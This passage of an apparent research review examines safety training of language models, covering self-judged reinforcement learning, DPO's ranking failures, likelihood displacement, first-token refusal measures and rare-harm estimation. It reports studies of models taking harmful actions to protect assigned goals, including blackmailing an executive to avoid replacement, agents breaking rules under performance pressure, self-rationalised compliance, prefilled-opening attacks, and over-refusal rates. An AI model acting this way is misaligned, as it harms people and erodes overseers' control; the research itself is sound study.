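SDGO (Self-Discrimination-Guided Optimization) changes the model itself. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces replies and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. Here the model also acts as the judge. It decides whether the request is harmful, whether its reply is harmful, and whether the reply is appropriate. Its three verdicts determine the reward:

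| Verdict on the request | Verdict on the reply | Reward if appropriate | Reward if inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Safe | 1 | −1 |
| Harmful | Harmful | – | −1 |
| Harmless | Safe | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Harmless | Harmful | – | −0.5 |

The appropriateness check is meant to keep the model from being rewarded for safe but useless replies. Refusing a harmless question without good reason receives −0.5 instead of 0.5. A harmful reply always counts as inappropriate.

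The model writes eight replies to each request, and training compares each reply's reward with the group's average. Suppose the model judges a request harmful, then refuses it properly twice and complies six times. Each refusal gets a reward of 1 and each compliant reply gets −1, so the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives each refusal a score of about 1.7 and each compliant reply about −0.6, so training makes refusals more likely. A further penalty keeps the model close to its original version. Ding, Sun and colleagues trained for three rounds on 2,000 requests each.

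The test of SDGO used 480 new harmful requests, disguised in four ways that had all appeared in training. It compared SDGO with ordinary fine-tuning on safe replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and with two prompts, one that reminds the model to be responsible and one that shows it an example of a refusal. The last column gives over-refusal on 250 harmless requests that sound harmful.

| Model and method | Harmful replies | Safety gap | School mathematics | Harmless requests refused |
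|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no defense | 34% | 36% | 88% | 6% |
| Reminder | 11% | 29% | 88% | 26% |
| Example of a refusal | 0% | 0% | 33% | 18% |
| Fine-tuning | 4% | 4% | 86% | 12% |
| SDGO | 0% | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no defense | 81% | 68% | 94% | 2% |
| Reminder | 41% | 31% | 92% | 4% |
| Example of a refusal | 29% | 41% | 95% | 3% |
| Fine-tuning | 6% | 6% | 90% | 17% |
| SDGO | 0% | 1% | 91% | 6% |

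SDGO nearly eliminated the gap in both models with little loss of ability. It also generalized fairly well. On other harmful requests, including some disguised in ways not seen in training, the gap fell from 37% to 0% for Llama and from 40% to 2% for Qwen. Over-refusal rose modestly, by four percentage points in each model.

A small gap is weak evidence of good judgment, though. A prompt with a single example of a refusal also reduced Llama's gap to zero, but Llama's mathematics score fell from 88% to 33%. The same prompt left Qwen with a gap of 41%. The gap can also stay large when a model becomes safer. The reminder cut Llama's harmful replies by two-thirds but reduced its gap only from 36% to 29%, because most of the remaining gap consisted of safe replies to requests that Llama had judged harmless.

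The figures also imply that SDGO changed the models' verdicts. Before training, Llama judged about 72% of the test requests harmful (21% where it complied and 51% where it replied safely). After training, it gave no harmful replies and had no gap, so it must have judged essentially all of the requests harmful. Qwen's rate rose from about 75% to 99%. The models may have become better at recognizing harm, or just more likely to call a disguised request harmful. The reward could encourage the second outcome, since a model receives 1 for properly refusing a request it calls harmful but only 0.5 for helping with one it calls harmless. Including disguised harmless requests in the test would have shown which had happened.

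### Reasoning models and harmless controls

*Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) partly controls for the possibility that models call every request harmful. It tested seven models that had learned to write out long chains of reasoning, mostly for mathematics and code. It measured recognition of harm by the probability that a model ranks a random harmful request as more harmful than a random harmless one. A model that calls everything harmful would score only 0.5, but these models scored close to 1. Without further safety training, they still complied with roughly 65% to 90% of undisguised harmful requests. A habit of saying "harmful" therefore cannot explain the gap between judgment and compliance for undisguised requests.

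Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, suggest how a model can recognize that a request is harmful and still comply. The reasoning models they tested labeled 95% to 99% of 313 plain harmful requests unsafe but gave harmful answers to between 60% and 95% of them. When asked how to steal customers' credit card details, one model assumed that the user was a security professional testing a shop's defenses. Such rationalizations appeared in only some of the harmful answers. In those cases, the model may have changed its assessment while reasoning, so the label it gave in a separate prompt may not match the assessment behind its answer.

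Asking these models to consider the user's intent first was not enough to stop them from complying with harmful requests. In one example from In and colleagues, a model reasoned that a sexist email would be unethical, then wrote it because the user had asked. The researchers therefore trained models on 1,000 examples in which the reasoning restates the request, says whether it is harmful, and then either stops or solves the task. In an eight-billion-parameter model, average compliance with harmful requests fell from 83.5% to 4.8%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.4% to 14%. With 3,000 examples, the rate of refusals of harmless requests was only 2.4%. Training without the explicit judgment still reduced compliance to 15.6%, so much of the benefit came from other parts of the training.

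The mix of examples mattered more. When none of the 1,000 examples were harmless requests, the model refused 84.8% of the harmless requests in the test. When 500 of them were, it complied with 73.8% of the harmful requests in the test.

### Replications on newer models

The gap persists in some newer models, but its size depends heavily on the model and the subject. In *Unpredictable Safety*, Bugaud (2026) wrote 140 scenarios, each in two versions, one asking the model to identify a harm and the other asking for help causing it. Five open-weight models recognized the harm but gave substantial help in 4% of cases about human trafficking and 79% of cases about surveillance. However, the recognition prompt stated that there was a harm to identify, so it tested whether the model could describe the harm, not whether it would notice it.

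Across all subjects, the closed models GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 helped with 9% and 0.2% of the harmful requests, compared with about 42% for the open models. Bugaud used the closed models through GitHub Copilot, a coding product whose own instructions and filters may have prevented some harmful replies.

The gap also appears when models choose actions. *Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models on matched versions of workplace tasks, with a policy that allowed an action in one version and forbade it in the other. In 60 cases where the action was possible but forbidden, the study compared each model's verdict with the likelihoods it assigned to the available actions. Qwen3 32B correctly judged that the action should be blocked but still preferred it in 16 cases, Mistral Small in 35 and Gemma 3 27B in all 60. Putting the verdict "BLOCK" in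 the prompt strongly shifted all three models' preferences, which may be why asking for a judgment before an answer can help.

Two studies of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, come closer to testing a model's view of its own conduct. The first, *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), whose results now include models from 2026, put agents under pressure to meet performance targets and then asked each model to judge its own misconduct. GPT-5.5 called 14 of its 17 bad runs unethical, and Gemini 3.1 Pro called 31 of its 35 unethical. Claude Opus 4.7 had no bad runs. These rates cover only runs with misconduct, so a model that called every run unethical would score 100%.

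*Lumen-bench* (2026) compares a model's words and actions within the same response. In 8.57% of 16,822 cases where a model made a substantive tool call, it took a harmful action while refusing or objecting in words. The rate was 50% for Llama 4 Scout and 1% for GPT-4.1. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made no substantive tool calls, so the benchmark could not measure whether their words and actions agree.

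## Preference training and the likelihood of refusals

Chatbots learn to refuse partly through preference training, which uses pairs of replies with one marked as better. The most common methods do not guarantee that the better reply becomes the more likely one, because they reward a model for improving on its starting point, however bad that was. A model can therefore have good training statistics and still give a harmful reply a higher likelihood than the refusal it was supposed to learn.

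### RLHF and DPO

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model to give higher scores to the replies that people preferred. They then have the language model write replies and adjust it so that its replies score higher. To keep it from drifting into odd text that scores well, they subtract a penalty of β × (log *P* − log *P*<sub>ref</sub>) from each score. Here *P* is the likelihood the model gives its reply, *P*<sub>ref</sub> is the likelihood under a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before this training, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

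Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model and trains on the pairs directly. Developers still use it: *Jais 2* (2026) describes applying it to a new family of Arabic-centric open models. For a refusal *R* marked as better than a harmful reply *H*, the DPO margin is

margin = β × {[log *P*(*R*) − log *P*<sub>ref</sub>(*R*)] − [log *P*(*H*) − log *P*<sub>ref</sub>(*H*)]}.

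Each square bracket is the change in a reply's log-probability since training began. Training minimizes −log σ(margin), where σ is the same function as in RankAlign's loss. The margin starts at zero, and a positive margin means that the refusal has become more likely relative to the harmful reply. DPO's usual accuracy score counts a pair as correct whenever the margin is positive. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) explains that such a score measures improvement over the reference model, not which reply is now more likely.

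### A pair that counts as learned

Suppose the log-probabilities of the two replies change as follows:

| | Reference model | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | −20 | −15 | +5 |
| Harmful reply | −10 | −12 | −2 |
| Refusal minus harmful reply | −10 | −3 | +7 |

The margin is +7β, so the pair counts as learned. But the harmful reply is still ahead by 3 nats (a nat is a difference of 1 in the natural logarithm), so it is about 20 times (e<sup>3</sup>) as likely as the refusal. Before training, it was about 22,000 times as likely.

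The training signal also weakens as the margin grows. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) gives each pair's weight in DPO's updates as σ(−margin), which starts at 0.5. In this example, the weight falls only to 0.33 with β = 0.1, but it falls to 0.001 with β = 1, so the pair has almost no effect on training even though its order is still wrong. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this "premature satisfaction" in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*.

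Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, describe a real case like the example. They used DPO to train a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters to prefer refusals to its own harmful replies. By the end of training, accuracy on the training pairs was close to 100% and the average margin was 1.03, with β = 0.1. Their figures imply that the refusals gained 8.5 nats on average, making them about 5,000 times as likely as before, while the harmful replies lost 1.8 nats. Yet the model refused none of 16 new harmful requests.

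The refusals may have started too far behind for a gain of that size to matter. Menezes and colleagues add that the margin is computed on two fixed texts, whereas a sampled reply depends heavily on which token the model picks first. Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals, which raises their likelihood directly, worked much better. After it, the next version of the model refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests, up from about 1% to 3%, though it also wrongly refused 9.2% of 184 legitimate ones. The test of preference training used only sixteen requests and a model that is tiny by current standards, but it shows that a model can reach a nearly perfect training score without visibly changing its behavior.

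### Ranking accuracy in trained models

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured how often models give the preferred reply the higher likelihood, which they call ranking accuracy. Well-known models of the time, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B IT, scored below 60% on most of the preference datasets. Preference training had made little difference. On a dataset of conversations from Anthropic, Tulu 2 scored 51.8% before DPO and 51.4% after, and Zephyr went from 49.5% to 50.9%.

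These scores divide each log-probability by the length of the reply. Without that correction, many fall below 50%, partly because people tend to prefer longer replies, which have lower likelihoods. The datasets also mostly compare two ordinary answers, and people often disagree about which is better. On one synthetic dataset, most models scored above 90%, including several with no preference training. The low scores therefore do not show how often a model ranks a harmful reply above a refusal, because those two usually differ more clearly than two ordinary answers do.

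To find out how high the scores could be, Chen and colleagues worked out what perfect training would achieve. If a share α of raters prefer the refusal, the ideal result of either RLHF or DPO satisfies

*P*(*R*) / *P*(*H*) = [*P*<sub>ref</sub>(*R*) / *P*<sub>ref</sub>(*H*)] × [α / (1 − α)]<sup>1/β</sup>.

Suppose 90% of raters in the worked example prefer the refusal. The last factor then adds (log 9)/β to the refusal's log-probability advantage. With β = 0.1 that is 22 nats, which turns a deficit of 10 into a lead of 12. With β = 1 it is only 2.2 nats, so the harmful reply stays ahead by 7.8 even after perfect training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, prove more generally that a model can keep lowering its DPO loss while still preferring the worse reply, if the reference model favors that reply strongly enough. The ideal RLHF model can prefer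 the worse reply too, because RLHF also penalizes departures from the reference model.

However, the choice of β explains only a small part of the low scores. On a dataset with several human ratings per pair, Llama 2 7B Chat scored 53%, while its median ideal accuracy across values of β was 97%. Across models and scoring methods, the gap between ideal and actual accuracy ranged from 19 to 59 percentage points.

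Much of the disagreement arises because DPO seldom corrects pairs in which the model gives the rejected response a higher likelihood than the preferred one. Chen and colleagues trained three models and followed individual pairs. In Pythia 2.8B, fewer than 10% of the pairs that began in the wrong order had been corrected when held-out loss was lowest. Further training corrected more of them, but by then the model was overfitting. Until that point, DPO mostly widened the margin on pairs that were already in the right order.

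Their theorem shows why the loss doesn't reveal this. If the worse reply starts *c* nats ahead, the model ranks the pair correctly only once the pair's loss falls to −log σ(β*c*). With β = 0.1, every pair starts with a loss of 0.69. In the worked example, where *c* is 10, the loss ends at 0.40, above the required 0.31. If *c* were 50, the loss would have to fall to 0.007. Large gaps are more common between long replies, and the pairs Chen and colleagues found hardest to correct were much longer than the easy ones.

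Recent work has reduced the problem but not removed it. Yuan and colleagues found that even a reference model chosen to suit the task ranked about 45% of the pairs in a common dataset wrongly. Their method, HyPO, treats the reference as neutral on such pairs. In the worked example, the margin would then be −3β instead of +7β, so training would keep raising the preferred reply's likelihood relative to the other's. HyPO raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 55.9% under DPO to 60.4%, and a GPT-4 judge preferred its replies to DPO's 55.9% of the time. The method can backfire when the label is wrong and the reference model's ranking is correct.

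Higher ranking accuracy does not always mean better replies. Chen and colleagues compared Pythia's ranking accuracy with its win rate, or how often a GPT-4 judge preferred its replies to a baseline. Both rose early in training, while the model was still close to the reference model, but later the win rate fell as ranking accuracy kept rising. Chen and colleagues suggest that pushing the margin too far damages the writing ability a model acquired in its original training. They tested only one small model, but *AMaPO* (2025) likewise treats ranking accuracy as a predictor of quality only within a certain distance of the reference model.

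### Likelihood displacement

The margin can also grow while the refusal becomes less likely. Suppose the refusal's log-probability falls from −20 to −25 and the harmful reply's from −10 to −30. The margin is +15β and the refusal is now the more likely of the two, but both have lost probability to other texts. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred reply's likelihood during such training. It is harmless if the probability moves to an equally good refusal in other words, but dangerous if it moves to a different harmful reply.

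They first showed the effect with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes".

The cause is how a model scores tokens. It represents the text so far as a list of numbers, or vector, and each possible next token as another vector. Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results gives the token's score, and higher scores become higher probabilities. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the text's vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never". The two words have similar meanings, so the subtraction cancels much of what they share, including the negation. Moving in the remaining direction may raise a third word's score more than it raises the score of "No".

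In this invented example, the vectors have two entries, and the first is negative for words of denial. The vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never" is (0, 2), and training adds exactly this difference to the text's vector.

| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−2, 1) | +2 | 85% | 70% |
| Never | (−2, −1) | −2 | 10% | 0.15% |
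| Yes | (2, 2) | +4 | 5% | 30% |

Before training, "No" was 8.5 times as likely as "Never". It is now about 460 times as likely, so the training met its goal. But "Yes" is six times as likely as it was before.

For longer replies, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure called the CHES score. The score is *H*<sup>+</sup> · *H*<sup>−</sup> − *H*<sup>+</sup> · *H*<sup>+</sup>, where *H*<sup>+</sup> is the sum of the model's internal vectors over all positions in the preferred reply and *H*<sup>−</sup> is the same sum for the other reply. A high score means that the model represents the two replies similarly. When they trained models on groups of 512 pairs, groups with higher scores caused larger falls in the preferred replies' likelihood. The number of edits needed to turn one reply into the other did not predict these falls.

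Safety training data often contains pairs of similar replies. Razin and colleagues had Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct each write two replies to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A judge model labeled the replies, and refusals counted as better than other replies. Both models already refused most of the time, so both replies were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. In those cases, a reward model picked the better one. After DPO on these pairs, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Refusal was the only goal of the training, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the result.

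Razin and colleagues propose dropping preference pairs whose replies are too similar. When they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, which measure this similarity, DPO raised refusal rates above their starting level. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but keeping more made refusals fall again. Adding a term that directly raises the likelihood of the preferred reply, as FLORA does, prevented the fall but increased refusals less. Training on more varied, human-labeled replies also avoided the problem. These results concern unsafe prompts, so they don't show whether the filtered training also increases over-refusal.

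Razin and colleagues do not claim that displacement is usually harmful, and DPO has improved many models. But the effect has persisted. *ACPO* (2026) tracked it in models that process images as well as text, and found that under DPO the preferred replies briefly gained likelihood relative to the reference, then steadily lost it. Interference between pairs may contribute, since *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that a training step on one reply also raises the likelihood of others with similar meanings. Researchers are still proposing new loss functions to prevent displacement, as in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026). *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still cites the Gemma result as a reason to look for alternatives.

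Likelihood displacement and DPO's failure to correct wrong rankings are separate problems. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, the preferred reply was often more likely than the rejected one throughout training, so a model could have high ranking accuracy and still refuse less often than before training.

### Learned preferences and explicit verdicts

A model's implicit reward for any reply is β × (log *P* − log *P*<sub>ref</sub>), and the DPO margin is the difference between the implicit rewards of two replies. The model can also state which reply is better, so researchers can compare its stated preference with the one implied by these rewards.

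In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) had Mistral 7B write replies, judge them, and train with DPO on its own verdicts. Over three rounds, the implicit reward and the explicit judgment disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance. They disagreed almost as often on pairs from the latest round of training as on new ones. Both replies in a pair came from the same model, so many may have been about equally good, which would make the verdicts noisy. Even so, a developer who lets a model label its own training data, as SDGO also does, cannot assume that training will align the model's preferences with its verdicts. Zhou and colleagues reduced the conflict by penalizing disagreement and training only on pairs where both measures agreed.

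A model can have an accurate implicit reward and still be unable to write good replies. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained Pythia-1B on pairs of routes through a network, only one of which visited every point once and returned to the start. On new networks, the model's implicit reward picked the valid route 99.3% of the time, but the model never produced a valid route itself. This can happen because, by their theorem, the total probability of right answers need not grow by more than a factor of e<sup>δ/β</sup> for the implicit reward to put every right answer ahead of every wrong one by δ. With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, which would raise a chance of one in a trillion to only one in 45 million.

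The same study found that implicit rewards depend heavily on exact wording. Raising the reward of one reply may not raise, and can even lower, the reward of another reply that means the same thing. This implies that a large margin for "I can't help with that" is only weak evidence of a large margin for "Sorry, I won't do this". Reward models that read the reply and output a score handled paraphrases better, as did models trained to answer "Yes" when asked whether a reply is good.

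### When sampled replies are enough

A developer might object that the likelihoods of prewritten replies matter little if the model refuses when it should. The worked example supports this. After training, the harmful reply has a probability of about 6 in a million and the prewritten refusal about 3 in 10 million, so their order is little evidence of how often the model refuses with different wording. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of model quality.

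Sampling is the better test when the developer controls the prompt format and sampling settings, tests requests like those users will send, and draws enough replies to detect the failure rate that matters. The last condition is hard to meet because even rare failures matter. A harmful reply that appears once in 1,000 attempts would appear about 1,000 times in a million such requests, and an attacker can keep asking until the model gives a harmful reply.

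Likelihoods matter more when the model does not generate the whole reply. Anyone running an open-weight model can write the first words of its answer, and the model then continues from an opening it would rarely have produced itself. Likelihoods also matter when software uses them as scores, for example to select one of several candidate replies or to label training data. In both cases, text that the model almost never samples can still affect the outcome.

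*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) adds up the probabilities of a predefined set of refusals. During the early and middle stages of safety training, this total reached about 10% for ordinary harmless prompts. The paper treats such a rise as a warning even when the model still answers, because small changes could make it over-refuse. The sum leaves out any refusal whose wording is not in the set, so it can understate how often a model will refuse.

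## Refusal and harm measured in token probabilities and internal activations

Whether a model refuses to do harm can depend on the answer format. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from 2024, the same conflicts in several formats. The model chose between two letters in one format, wrote a sentence or called a software tool in others, and worked through a simulated mailbox in the most realistic one.

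In each conflict, the model can preserve a goal only by doing harm. The design follows earlier safety tests, including one in which models blackmailed an executive to avoid replacement. The 14 goals range from avoiding ten minutes offline to preventing 100 deaths. The 18 harms range from sending an internal meeting schedule to an outsider to canceling an emergency dispatch and leaving someone to die. Pairing each goal with each harm gives 252 conflicts. A "harmful" choice is not always wrong, since many people would send a scheduling message in a colleague's name to save 100 lives.

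### From a one-letter choice to an action

In the shortest format, the prompt states the conflict in a few lines and offers two options, A and B. Jaipersaud and Creager read the probabilities of the two letters and compute

margin = log *P*(letter for the harmful option) − log *P*(letter for refusing).

If only these two letters are considered, the margin is the log-odds of choosing the harmful option. The researchers average over ten versions of each prompt, using five wordings with the options in both orders.

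They also asked the model which of two losses was worse and which of two harms was more severe. From these judgments they calculated an importance score for each goal and a severity score for each harm, and then used the scores to predict the margins:

margin ≈ α + β<sub>G</sub> × importance − β<sub>H</sub> × severity.

The equation explained 56% of the variation among conflicts that the researchers had left out when fitting it. Importance alone explained 23%, and severity alone 30%. The model's choices therefore partly follow its explicit judgments of importance and severity. When the researchers instead estimated the effect of each goal and each harm directly from the choices, the explained variation rose to 81%. Some goals and harms evidently affect the model's choices more or less than its judgments about them imply.

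To find out whether the model acts on its choice, the researchers added a second step. After the letter, the prompt tells the model to call one of two tools, one that does the harm and one that declines. The researchers inserted each letter in turn, so they could also measure what follows a letter that the model would rarely choose. Let *w* be the probability of choosing the harmful letter, *q*<sub>1</sub> the rate of harmful tool calls after that letter, and *q*<sub>0</sub> the rate after the letter for refusing. Then

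rate of harmful tool calls = *w* × *q*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *w*) × *q*<sub>0</sub>.

Across all the conflicts, *q*<sub>1</sub> was 98.1% and *q*<sub>0</sub> was 3.4%. If the model chooses harm with 60% probability, the rate is 0.6 × 0.981 + 0.4 × 0.034, or 60.2%, so the letter probabilities closely predicted the tool calls.

The letter stays in the transcript, however, so the model may be following its earlier answer. The experiment shows that Qwen acts consistently with an answer it has just given, but it doesn't test how well the letter probabilities would predict its action in a conversation without the letter.

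### How context and tools change the harmful rate

A choice between two letters forces a decision, but a longer reply can avoid one, for example by passing the problem to a human. Jaipersaud and Creager therefore sample longer replies repeatedly and have another model label each one as harmful, as a refusal, or as neither. The usual headline figure in such safety tests, the share of all replies that are harmful, is then a product:

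harmful rate = rate of reaching a decision × harmful share of decisions.

Suppose two models each act harmfully in 30 of 1,000 runs. The first refuses in the other 970, so it decides in every run and chooses harm in 3% of them (100% × 3% = 3%). The second refuses in 70 runs and never reaches a decision in 900, so it decides in 10% of runs and chooses harm in 30% of those (10% × 30% = 3%). Both have the same overall rate of harm, but the second model chooses harm ten times as often when it decides.

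The next table compares formats on 94 of the conflicts, each set in a fictional scenario. The harmful share in the last row follows from the other two figures.

| Format | Reaches a decision | Harmful share of decisions | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two letters | 100% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| One sentence describing the next action | 91.7% | 52.1% | 47.8% |
| One tool call | 86.9% | 84.9% | 73.8% |
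| Mailbox; the prompt states the facts and the harmful option | – | – | 45.3% |
| Mailbox; relevant messages are open, but the model must work out what to do | – | – | 25.4% |
| Mailbox; the model must also find the messages | 16% | about 18% | 2.8% |

Fictional context made the model much more likely to refuse. For the two-letter choice, the margin with context was roughly −7.53 + 1.10 × the margin without it. A margin of 5, or a 99% probability of choosing harm, would become about −2, or 12%. The conflicts stayed in a similar order (rank correlation 0.69), so the short prompt still roughly indicated which were riskiest.

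Answering with a tool call had the opposite effect. The model reached a decision slightly less often than when it wrote a sentence, but far more of its decisions were harmful. A tester who asked Qwen to describe its next action would therefore have underestimated how often it takes the harmful step.

The 2.8% rate in the full mailbox may understate the risk, because 84% of those runs ended without either the harmful action or a refusal. An agent better at finding the relevant messages would reach a decision more often. If every run ended in a decision and the harmful share of decisions stayed the same, the rate would be about 18%. That share might well change, though, and the labels are imperfect. One of the researchers checked 30 mailbox runs and agreed with the judge model on 25.

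### When the first token and the reply disagree

Reading only the first token of a reply can also misidentify the model's answer. Researchers often score multiple-choice tests by comparing the probabilities that the reply begins with each option letter. Suppose a model begins with "Sure" 97% of the time, "C" 2% and "A" 1%. This method records C, although the model may nearly always choose A after "Sure", or may decline to choose.

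Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the answer indicated by a model's first token differed from the answer in its full reply. They tested six chat models on 414 survey questions about public issues and used a classifier to extract the answer from each reply. The two answers differed 66.2% of the time for Llama 2 7B Chat and 13.3% of the time for the version with 70 billion parameters. Refusals caused many of the mismatches, but a considerable number were unrelated to safety.

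The prompt's wording also affected the mismatch. Telling a model to start with a single letter reduced it in five of the six models, but adding a sample question with "Answer: C" often increased it. With the sample question, Llama 2 70B gave "C" the highest first-token probability about 85% of the time, up from 32% with the instruction alone, while the answers in its full replies were spread more evenly.

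Scoring a model by its first tokens can understate or overstate how well its replies score. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, Llama 2 7B scored 41.0% by its replies but 34.9% by its first tokens. In the subject "moral scenarios", it refused every question, so its first-token score was far higher than its reply score and gave no sign of the refusals.

The follow-up *Look at the Text* (2024) found that small changes in the question affected the answers in full replies less than they affected first tokens. The two methods were about equally stable when they agreed, but they agreed consistently in only one of the models tested.

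These results are compatible with the 98% follow-through in Qwen. Jaipersaud and Creager put a letter into the conversation and then measured what the model did next. In the older tests, the letter with the highest probability was often one the model would not have written. Letter probabilities are most useful when the model actually answers with a letter, which a researcher can check by adding up the probabilities of all the option letters.

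### Refusal along the length of a reply

First-token probabilities can also measure refusal directly. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) noticed that each model tends to start its refusals in the same few ways, so they added up the probabilities of the tokens that usually begin a refusal and converted the sum to log-odds. This avoids much of the competition between wordings, because "I cannot help with that" and "I cannot write this" share a first token. For some models the list contains only "I", which can also begin a helpful reply, so the score is an approximation. In Gemma 2B, it still separated harmful requests from harmless ones.

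A first-token score is useful for predicting refusals because safety training has its largest effect at the start of a reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B on 330 harmful requests. The chat version of Llama opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma's with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. They then took harmful answers to the same requests and compared, token by token, each chat model's predictions with those of the same model before assistant training. The predictions differed most at the first few tokens and much less after that.

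Two experiments show that a reply's opening words strongly affect whether the rest is harmful. In one, Qi and colleagues started the base models' replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", without changing the models themselves. The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Text that begins with an apology seldom goes on to give instructions, and the models had learned this pattern from ordinary writing. In the other experiment, chat models were given the start of a harmful answer and continued it harmfully more than half the time, but they almost never gave harmful replies when they wrote the opening themselves.

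Qi and colleagues attribute the problem to the training data. People rarely write examples in which an assistant starts a harmful answer and then stops. During RLHF, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal produces few harmful openings, so it is rarely trained to recover from them. Adding examples that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals made the models more robust to several kinds of attack.

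The opening matters less for some other tasks. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely opening token a probability of 99.5% on school mathematics problems, and its twentieth most likely about 3 in 10 million. When the researchers forced the model to start with less likely tokens, its answers were correct almost as often. For these problems the first token mostly reflects style, so a very low probability for an opening does not by itself show that the model would answer badly after it.

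### Tokens that the untrained model favors

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) later examined what safety training leaves unfinished in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*. They counted "base-favored tokens", which had a higher probability before the model was trained as an assistant than after. At the start of a reply, they found about 45 such tokens for harmful requests and 30 for harmless ones. After the fifteenth token, the counts were about 35 and 25. Most of these tokens were punctuation, formatting or common words rather than harmful content.

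Bach and colleagues interpret these tokens as preferences of the untrained model that safety training failed to remove. But by definition, the tokens became less likely after training, so a high count may mean that training changed the model a lot at that point. This would explain why the counts are highest at the start, where Qi and colleagues also found the largest changes. The counts also come from comparing an untrained Llama 3.1 model with a chat model from the earlier Llama 3 release, so some of the differences may be unrelated to safety.

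Bach and colleagues found stronger evidence by lowering the scores of these tokens further while the model was writing, in proportion to how much the untrained model favored them. Attacks that supply the first four tokens of a harmful answer then succeeded 0.2% of the time, down from 47.5%. Eight of nine other benchmark scores changed by 1.2 points or less, and the ninth, for detecting toxic text, fell by 4.7. None of the nine measures over-refusal. The intervention exaggerates every difference between the chat model and the untrained one, so it shows that strengthening the effect of training can protect later parts of a reply, but not that punctuation caused the weakness.

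Training can also build the correction into the model. For Llama 2 7B Chat, this cut the success rate of such attacks from 23.0% to 0.5%. The simpler method of Qi and colleagues, which trains the model on replies that recover from a harmful opening, cut it to 0.8%.

Preference training can have the same weakness. The DPO margin adds up changes over a whole reply, so it can be large even if most of the change is in the opening. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) therefore measured how strongly training suppressed each token of 200 harmful replies. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with training in stages. The models trained in stages were also harder to attack with a prewritten opening.

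### Estimating rare harmful outputs

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used 313 plainly worded harmful requests to look for harmful replies too rare to show up in a few samples. They compared one reply at temperature 0 with 10,000 replies at temperature 1, and had another model judge which replies were harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful reply at temperature 0 | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
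|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Part of the increase may come from the higher temperature. The right-hand column is also sensitive to mistakes by the judge. A judge that wrongly labeled one safe reply in 10,000 as harmful would find at least one "harmful" reply to 63% of requests, even if the model never produced any. The rate of harmful replies to each request is a better measure than whether a single one appeared, because a rare labeling error changes the rate only slightly.

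Drawing 10,000 samples for every request is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. They draw replies from a variant of the model that produces harmful text more often, then correct for having used the variant. The estimate is the average, over all the sampled replies, of

*h* × (probability under the original model / probability under the variant),

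where *h* is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for any other.

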